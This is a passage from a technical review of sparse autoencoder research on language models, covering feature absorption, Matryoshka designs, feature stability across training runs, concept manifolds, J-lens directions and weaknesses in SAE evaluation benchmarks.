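| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

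The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance and took about 50 per cent longer to train, but they were better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Their automated interpretation scores were about the same. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most of their scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often got worse.

For example, in an SAE with 300 features for a smaller model trained on children's stories, one feature fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on girls' names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature that still fired on the name.

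However, the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. It can reduce its error on "short" by writing a little of v₂ as well as v₁. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka training as trading absorption for hedging. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to a general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss.

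In a synthetic test with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, the best compromise was to multiply the weight by about 0.75 at each step from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. SAEs weighted this way beat ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three kinds of test, but heavier inner weights did better on a fourth, which should have measured much the same thing as one of the three. Chanin and colleagues could not explain the disagreement. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every feature, because concepts differ in how often they occur together.

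Other work tries to improve or replace this design. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful features in every run or at every L0. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder to matching pursuit, which chooses the feature that best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. Matching pursuit alone doesn't remove the advantage of a mixed feature. If the activation vector is v₁ + v₂, a feature halfway between the two concepts has a larger dot product with it than either pure feature does, so matching pursuit would pick the mixed feature first and have nothing left to explain.

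### Do the data have to change?

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and similar faults come from short-sighted training objectives and that simple changes can fix them. Mencattini and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires changing the training data, not just the architecture or optimizer. Their conclusion is milder and calls for work on data, architecture and optimizers together.

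The experiments don't refute the stronger claim, if it is read strictly, because the cleaner features came with either a higher L0 or more error. With 50 synthetic concepts, raising L0 from 5 to 11 recovered the right features from the same data. Matryoshka SAEs cut absorption by 90 per cent with the same data and the same L0, but with slightly more error.

The increase in error or L0 can be small, though, and the claim doesn't establish its size. Losing two percentage points of explained variance is worthwhile for someone who wants features that fire when they should. The claim also applies only to SAEs that already have the best possible combination of error and L0. An SAE that falls short of that point after training could in principle become cleaner without an increase in either. So people who want cleaner features don't necessarily have to change the data.

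Changing the data may not be enough either. In the three-concept example, suppose i and j occur together only 5 per cent of the time instead of 20, and each occurs alone 12.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. A joint feature that fires only when both occur then gives an error of 0.35, worse than any separate pair. But a joint feature that fires at half strength on either concept gives an error of 0.175, still below the 0.20 of the best separate pair, though with a higher L0. Two features are too few for three concepts, however often they occur together. With a third feature, the SAE could represent all three separately with no error and an L0 equal to the mean number of active concepts.

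Absorption is even harder to remove by changing the training data. Researchers can choose text in which "short" is rarer, but the word still starts with S whenever it appears. According to the proof in *A is for Absorption*, absorption lowers the loss as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs. Removing that incentive would require leaving the specific concept out of the data altogether, and then the SAE would have no reason to learn a feature for it.

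Different data might still help with concepts that often but not always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. Mencattini and colleagues did not test this on a language model. Their analysis of real models used SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

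## Is there one correct set of features?

Even a dictionary that never mixed concepts might be only one of many equally good descriptions of a model's activations. SAE features are the network's own units only if independently trained dictionaries agree on them and the model uses their directions in a special way. Dictionaries currently agree only in part, and the best evidence that a model uses some directions in a special way is about directions that researchers found without an SAE.

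Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for a correct set of units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The set must be canonical, meaning unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no member divides into smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

### What changes as a dictionary grows

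Researchers must choose the number of features before training an SAE, and this choice affects which features it learns. A single feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Larger dictionaries can also have features for things that smaller ones missed, as Templeton and colleagues found for individual chemical elements.

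Leask and colleagues told these two cases apart by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Suppose an activation vector contains a concept with direction v. Adding a feature that writes v lowers the reconstruction error if the small SAE does not reconstruct v, but raises it if the small SAE already writes v, because the total is then 2v. So a feature that lowers the error is new, and one that raises it is a reworked version of something the small SAE already had.

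Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the paper uses cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2 small, features transplanted into the smaller SAE tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7 (an angle of more than about 45 degrees). The paper counts all such features as new, and uses a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

Their eight GPT-2 SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". When it is active, squared error is 0.59 higher than at other times in the smallest SAE, but only 0.29 higher in the second smallest. The smallest SAE is therefore missing something on those tokens that the second smallest captures.

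The researchers moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288 by adding new features and replacing the old versions of reworked ones. On average, both kinds of change lowered the error, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The larger ones probably were too, since the error was still falling at the top of the range, from 1.21 with 49,152 features to 1.14 with 98,304.

Some reworked features closely matched several features in the smaller SAE at once. We would expect this if the larger dictionary had merged simpler features into one, as with the "red triangle" feature described earlier, but not if it had only split the smaller SAE's features.

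### Breaking features into parts

If large dictionaries merge simpler features, it should be possible to take the merged ones apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They took the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 directions to rebuild each of them from about four parts on average. Here are three of the results:

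| SAE feature | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To test whether such lists are informative, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, where guessing would average 20 per cent. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each part with the most similar feature from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

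This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components. The four wrong candidates in the test were random features, so one informative component would often have been enough to rule them out. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. For Einstein, the unexplained part might be what separates him from other famous German scientists. Whether "Einstein" is atomic depends on whether the model handles that part as a unit, which we can't determine from decoder directions alone.

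### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Uniqueness is easier to test, because we can train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

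They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the two sets of features, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

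Many of the unshared features were not obviously meaningless. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE fired on short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and features shared by more seeds had higher scores on average. But anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the court citation feature.

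Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger version of the test, training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other 95. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because they used a smaller dictionary, which raises agreement, and compared only decoder directions.

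The average also hides a split. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contain it and unstable if at most 5 per cent do. The proportions depend on the design:

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
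| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

More training made the features more stable, but about 8 per cent of those in the main TopK design were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

Stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, so the researchers compared removing a set of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention surface details, and 39 per cent of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable features. The share of stable features fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the agreement comes largely from what the model learned in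 training.

Stability does not establish correctness, though, because the same bias may affect every run. Absorption, for example, lowers the training loss, so every run may learn the same absorbed features. In the table, sparser TopK SAEs agree more, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence suggests that very sparse SAEs mix more concepts. Disagreement between runs is more informative, since it shows that at least one of them has missed something or divided it differently.

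### When sparse coding has a unique answer

Mathematicians studied this problem well before SAEs. They assumed that each data vector is a sum of at most k directions from an unknown dictionary D, and asked when the data determine both the dictionary and the sums.

We first consider whether the sums are unique when we know D. The spark of D is the size of its smallest group of linearly dependent directions, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different sums of at most k directions. If two such sums gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equal to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

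A dictionary of merged features can easily fail this test. Let r, b, s and c be the directions for red, blue, square and circle, and suppose the dictionary has one feature for each coloured shape. Then

(r + s) + (b + c) = (r + c) + (b + s)

The left side stands for a red square and a blue circle, and the right side for a red circle and a blue square. The two sums are equal and use the same number of features with the same values, so they have the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The four directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 4, but uniqueness for k = 2 requires a spark of at least 5.

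When D is also unknown, the data must be varied enough to determine it. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if D has a high enough spark and the samples are numerous and diverse enough, only one dictionary fits them, up to the order and scale of its directions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends this to noisy data, where a dictionary that fits well must be close to the true one.

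These guarantees are hard to apply to language models. One version of the 2011 theorem assumes more random samples than there are ways to choose k directions from the dictionary. For k = 64 and a dictionary of 16,384 directions, that is more than 10¹⁸⁰ samples. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to check because computing it is NP-hard. A common substitute is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), no vector can be written as a combination of k or fewer directions in more than one way. But 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.035, so the guarantee can cover at most 14 active features. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had 64 active features. Uniqueness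 may still hold above 14, but this condition cannot establish it.

Real activations violate the assumptions in other ways. The number of concepts present varies from token to token. Some concepts never occur without others, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the data lack the variety the theorems require. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a guarantee for TopK SAEs, but that guarantee holds only with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, and the TopK SAEs in the table above left about a tenth of the variance unexplained.

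Even if there is one correct set of features, an SAE might not find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE's encoder is probably too simple to find the sparsest sums of features, even with the right dictionary. Paulo and Belrose argue that SAEs trained with different seeds differ because the SAE loss has many local minima, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

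### Concepts that are curves

All of these theorems assume that a concept is a single direction. Some concepts don't seem to be, and for those the question of which features are correct may have no answer.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains. In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that track this count. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once.

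They then looked at the same information without the dictionary by averaging the residual stream over all tokens with a given count, for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. When they rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The ten features mark places along the curve, and the model's count is a position on it.

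The curve affects what the model does. Removing the six dimensions at an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Replacing one count's average with another's within those dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions. The features led them to the mechanism, but the researchers call splitting it into many small pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation. With the curve, they could see that attention heads compare two counts by rotating the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. However, finding the curve requires knowing which quantity to look for. The ten features were fairly consistent across dictionaries of different sizes, so a curved concept does not always lead to arbitrary features.

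Different dictionaries can, however, represent the same data equally well. Suppose a concept takes values spread evenly around a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, can represent every point as a sum of the two nearest directions with positive weights. If we rotate all three by 10 degrees, they represent the points equally well, with the same average sparsity. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle, so which dictionary we get depends on the random seed.

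Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 concepts ordinary directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they occupied similar dimensions from run to run even though the features themselves differed. The researchers do not claim that this explanation accounts for every unstable feature.

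Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. None of the five SAE designs they tested captured a curve with a few features that spanned the space containing it and fired together along its whole length, though this is possible in principle. The information was spread over many more features than the curve had dimensions, and most features covered only part of the curve. For years, some features fired on a particular decade and others on a particular last digit, which recurs every ten years.

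The SAE's design influences how it divides such a space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each encoder has built-in assumptions about geometry. A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. A TopK SAE suits concepts that differ in angle. But k is the same for every input, so the design implicitly treats all concepts as having the same number of dimensions, even if one is a single direction and another fills a plane.

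"Projecting Assumptions" reports that SAEs missed concepts when trained on data that broke their encoders' assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The paper introduces another encoder, SpaDE, which allows for both curved boundaries and varying dimensions, and which found concepts that the others had missed. It does not present SpaDE as a universal SAE, because it argues that no design suits every geometry. Two SAEs of different designs may therefore disagree because each is suited to different concepts, and longer training would not make them agree.

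### What researchers conclude

Some researchers take these results as a reason to build better dictionaries. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritise consistent features. It treats disagreement between runs as a fault to correct and cites the uniqueness theorems as evidence that consistency is achievable. The stable half of each GPT-2 dictionary supports this view. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built new SAEs from them. After a little more training, these SAEs explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. During that training, however, some features drifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

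Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, take the more pragmatic view that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes to see which suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

A more radical view is that the search rests on a mistaken picture of how networks work. Its supporters accept that many concepts correspond to directions. They doubt the much stronger claim, often called the strong feature hypothesis, that a long enough list of directions with simple meanings would describe everything a network computes. They have several reasons:

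- There may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and a dictionary can always divide it further, until it has one entry for every example in the data.
- A direction can have a clear job without standing for anything in the text. A program that repeats a step uses a counter, but we would not learn what the counter does from the inputs on which it is high.
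- A system can act on knowledge that it does not store as a direction. A chess program may prefer a move because it searched 200 moves ahead, and no single internal value then holds the reason.

These arguments show that the strong hypothesis could fail, but they don't show that it does fail in language models. They matter most to anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by listing all its features. Someone looking for examples of worrying behaviour needs only the weaker claim, which has much better support.

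The evidence favours the pragmatic view for current SAEs, since their features depend on the seed, the size and the design. This does not rule out a correct set that current methods recover only in part. These comparisons are all between dictionaries. Another approach is to examine which directions the model itself treats differently.

### Directions tied to words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found the directions as follows:

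1. At one layer and token, imagine adding a small vector to the residual stream. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer stream at that token and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes this effect.
2. Average the Jacobian over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. This removes effects that are specific to one context and gives a single matrix J for the layer.
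3. Multiply J by the unembedding matrix W, which turns the final-layer stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Each row of WJ is a direction for one token. Roughly, a small push along it raises that token's average score more than an equal push in any other direction. These directions are called J-lens vectors. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

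In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high among the tokens whose J-lens vectors matched the activation. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

They also tested whether other directions would have worked as well. For each of many concepts, they averaged the model's activations when it was asked about the concept, then split the average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. Some gap is expected, since the method selects directions for their effect on words. But the size of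 the gap means that most of what the model represents about a concept has little influence on whether it can name it.

Effects on other tasks follow less directly from how the J-lens directions are defined. Removing the strongest J-lens directions at each token lowered accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning, almost to zero in the most severe version of the removal. It hardly affected sentiment classification or extracting answers from a passage.

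The most direct evidence that these directions are privileged comes from the model's weights. The researchers fed single directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs about 10 times as large as random directions did, while the directions that individual neurons write produced outputs about as large as random ones. Among SAE features, those most closely aligned with the J-space produced the largest outputs.

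Attention gave a similar result. The researchers searched for heads that copy J-lens vectors from one token to another strongly and without scrambling them. The top 1 per cent of heads copied these vectors far better than the best heads for a rotated set, with the same angles between its vectors, copied that set. In another experiment, they inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Switching off the top J-lens heads cut the rate at which it named the concept from 54 per cent to 9 per cent. Switching off random heads did not reduce it.

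Some of this may follow from how the vectors are computed. J measures how strongly later layers respond to a push, so its rows tend to favour directions that the next layer amplifies. A rotated copy loses that advantage as well as any connection with words. A better control would be a set of directions with equally large effects on later layers but no link to particular words. The experiments on reasoning make it unlikely that this bias explains everything, but the factor of 10 probably overstates how much the link to words matters.

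Even taken at face value, the J-space would be a small privileged set. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the activation variance, and about 25 vectors were active at a time. It worked in this way only in layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Most SAE features lie largely outside it, and many of those track syntax and other routine information.

The J-lens does not provide a canonical list of features either. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so an activation has no unique decomposition into them, and the limit on how many vectors a sum can include is partly arbitrary. Each vector belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no vector of its own. Two people who compute the vectors will get similar results, but only because the vocabulary fixes the list in advance. This is a weaker kind of agreement than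 two SAEs finding the same features. The researchers consider the method an approximation. In some layers, the SAE features closest to the J-space produced larger MLP outputs than the J-lens vectors did, so the model's privileged directions may differ slightly from the J-lens vectors.

An independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium found that the J-lens did worse than the older logit lens, which applies W directly to the middle layers, as if J were the identity matrix. Over 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also did better on tokens up to five places ahead, where the J-lens should have had an advantage.

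The test has serious weaknesses as a replication. It averaged the Jacobian over 30 texts, and later 150, instead of 1,000. A few unusual positions were distorting that average, since excluding the first 32 tokens of each text improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. The J-lens still did worse after this change. It is also not meant to predict the next token, and in Anthropic's own results it rarely does so before the last few layers. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models and may have no comparable workspace. The result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on small models, but the test did not check whether J-lens vectors have unusually strong connections to the weights. Repeating the MLP and attention measurements on open models of several sizes would test that directly.

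## Can we tell whether a feature stands for one concept?

Researchers have no list of a language model's true concepts, so they have to judge SAE features by indirect tests, such as automated interpretation. A feature that mixes concepts can score well on these tests, and so can a dictionary whose directions are partly random.

### What a few examples can hide

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a hypothetical feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles to show how a test can miss half of what a feature does. If Socrates activates the feature more strongly, all its top examples will mention Socrates and it will look monosemantic. Random text won't reveal the mistake either. If the feature fires on one token in 10,000, a small random sample will probably contain neither name. A judge who believes that the feature means "Socrates" will then correctly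 predict that it doesn't fire anywhere in the sample.

Most tests therefore include some text that activates the feature, but then the score depends on which text the researchers choose. In SAEBench, for example, only four of the snippets are sure to activate the feature. If all four mention Socrates, the incomplete description can get a perfect score.

A partial description can score well even on the more balanced test by Paulo and colleagues, in which half the snippets are active. If half of the active snippets mention Socrates and the other half mention Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" is right on three quarters of the test, a score of 0.75. Their median detection score for a large SAE was 0.74, so a typical score is compatible with a description that covers only half of what activates a feature.

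Even with a better description, someone still has to judge whether it names one concept. If the explainer sees both kinds of text and writes "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", the score rises to 1, although the feature still responds to two unrelated things.

### Features that miss part of their concept

A feature can also miss much of the text about a concept, even if it fires only on that concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, without a description of the feature, and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

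Of 10,000 features sampled from a million-feature SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 could be tested. Of these, 1,347 had interpretation scores of at least 0.9 and so appeared to stand for one concept. But 82 of those 1,347 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

With only ten snippets per feature, some of the 82 may be due to chance. If every one of the 1,347 features really fired on 80 per cent of similar text, about 44 would still fire on five or fewer of their ten snippets. But almost none would fire on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23.

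The language model might also have written poor imitations. To check, the researchers showed people 62 of the snippets that had failed to activate the feature they were written for, mixed with snippets that had activated it and snippets written for other features. People rated 79 per cent of the failures as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the snippets that had activated the feature.

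These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers excluded rare features and features that often stopped firing when the examples that activated them were shortened. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the sample. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, both in SAEs with up to a million features and across seven SAE designs. Absorption, which also increases with dictionary size, would produce this pattern.

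### Telling the meanings of a word apart

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAEs separate different meanings of the same word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For example, "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap between someone's teeth in the other.

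For each pair, they found the SAE feature that was most active on the word in each sentence. An SAE passes if the top features match when the meanings match and differ when the meanings differ. They scored this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is how often the meanings match when the top features match, and recall is how often the top features match when the meanings match.

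On GPT-2 small, SAEs with an ordinary ReLU scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Researchers had developed the last two to reconstruct activations better at a given L0, but that improvement did not lead to higher scores on this test. SAEs in deeper layers were better at assigning different features to different meanings, which suggests that the model itself separates meanings gradually across layers.

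The ranking of designs is weaker evidence about monosemanticity. An SAE in which the same feature was always the most active would distinguish no meanings but still have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67. The test also ignores every feature except the most active one. A monosemantic feature for the written word "space" might be the most active in both sentences, with separate features for the two meanings slightly less active, and the SAE would fail the test.

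### Recovering known concepts

Synthetic data allow a more direct test because the true concepts are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave 3,200 concepts random directions in 100 dimensions and made activation vectors with about 20 concepts present at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the number and sparsity of the true concepts.

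In the first version, all the concepts were equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any feature in the BatchTopK dictionary.

The second version was more realistic, with some concepts about 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

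These percentages give every concept equal weight, whereas reconstruction error gives more weight to common concepts. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8 per cent of concepts account for about 55 per cent of all concept occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. Missing most of the list therefore lowers an SAE's explained variance much less than the percentages suggest. However, someone looking for a rare concept may still not find it, and unequal frequencies can't explain why three designs failed when all concepts were equally common.

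The test is also demanding because interference produces nonzero readings for absent concepts. With 20 random directions present in 100 dimensions, an absent concept typically has a reading of about 0.45, positive or negative, compared with about 1 for a concept that is present.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and about 34 present at a time, so the typical interference is about half as strong. But it includes two complications that Korznikov and colleagues left out: concepts are correlated, and many specific concepts occur only alongside a more general one. The SAEs have 4,096 features because the researchers assume an SAE always has fewer features than a language model has concepts.

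They treated each feature as a detector for the concept it matched best and calculated its F1 score. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. For every 100 tokens where its concept is present, a feature with that score might fire on 88 of them and on 12 others where the concept is absent. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The information is therefore available along single directions, but SAEs miss some of it.

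An F1 score of 0.88 and a recovery rate of 7 to 9 per cent of concepts measure different things. The F1 score describes only the features an SAE has learned. A concept that has no feature doesn't affect that score, but it counts as a failure in the recovery rate.

The two groups also disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK matched the true directions best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 at an L0 of 100, and Matryoshka came last with 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first but did not test TopK. The two groups used different similarity measures and L0 values. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the training settings from their own test, which may not have suited the new data. Choosing a design based on either ranking would be premature.

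In both studies, reconstruction was a poor guide to whether a feature stands for one concept. In SynthSAEBench, SAEs that encode by matching pursuit explained the most variance, but their features matched the concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but their features got worse, because the SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

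### SAEs with random parts

If high scores show that an SAE has learned a model's concepts, an SAE that is unable to learn them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines for real activations:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
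- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each feature fires stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder train.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests. The first was automated interpretation. The second was sparse probing, which finds the single feature that best separates text with a concept from text without it, then measures how accurately that feature classifies new text. The third was causal editing. For example, copying some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about which language people there speak.

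The baselines came close on all three, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160:

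| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines are also less random than they sound. Interpretation and probing depend on when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and two of the three baselines train the encoder freely, so it isn't surprising that their features respond to recognisable kinds of text.

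A soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept direction that was initially perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept, but training can still give it a large component along that concept's direction. Limiting the turn to 18 degrees lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

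The frozen encoder is the fairest comparison for claims about what features respond to, and it did worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30 per cent of its features had interpretation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, an untrained SAE scored about 0.55, barely above guessing. Training the encoder makes features easier to describe.

The editing result has a different weakness. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, and in Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, which a baseline can easily match. A supervised search also chooses which feature values to copy, and with tens of thousands of features available, it may find a useful combination even in a poor dictionary.

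Some of the gaps are small compared with measurement noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. From the spread, Chanin estimated that two single runs of one-feature probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is smaller than that. The gap in automated interpretation is larger than its threshold of 0.016, though the two studies scored interpretation differently.

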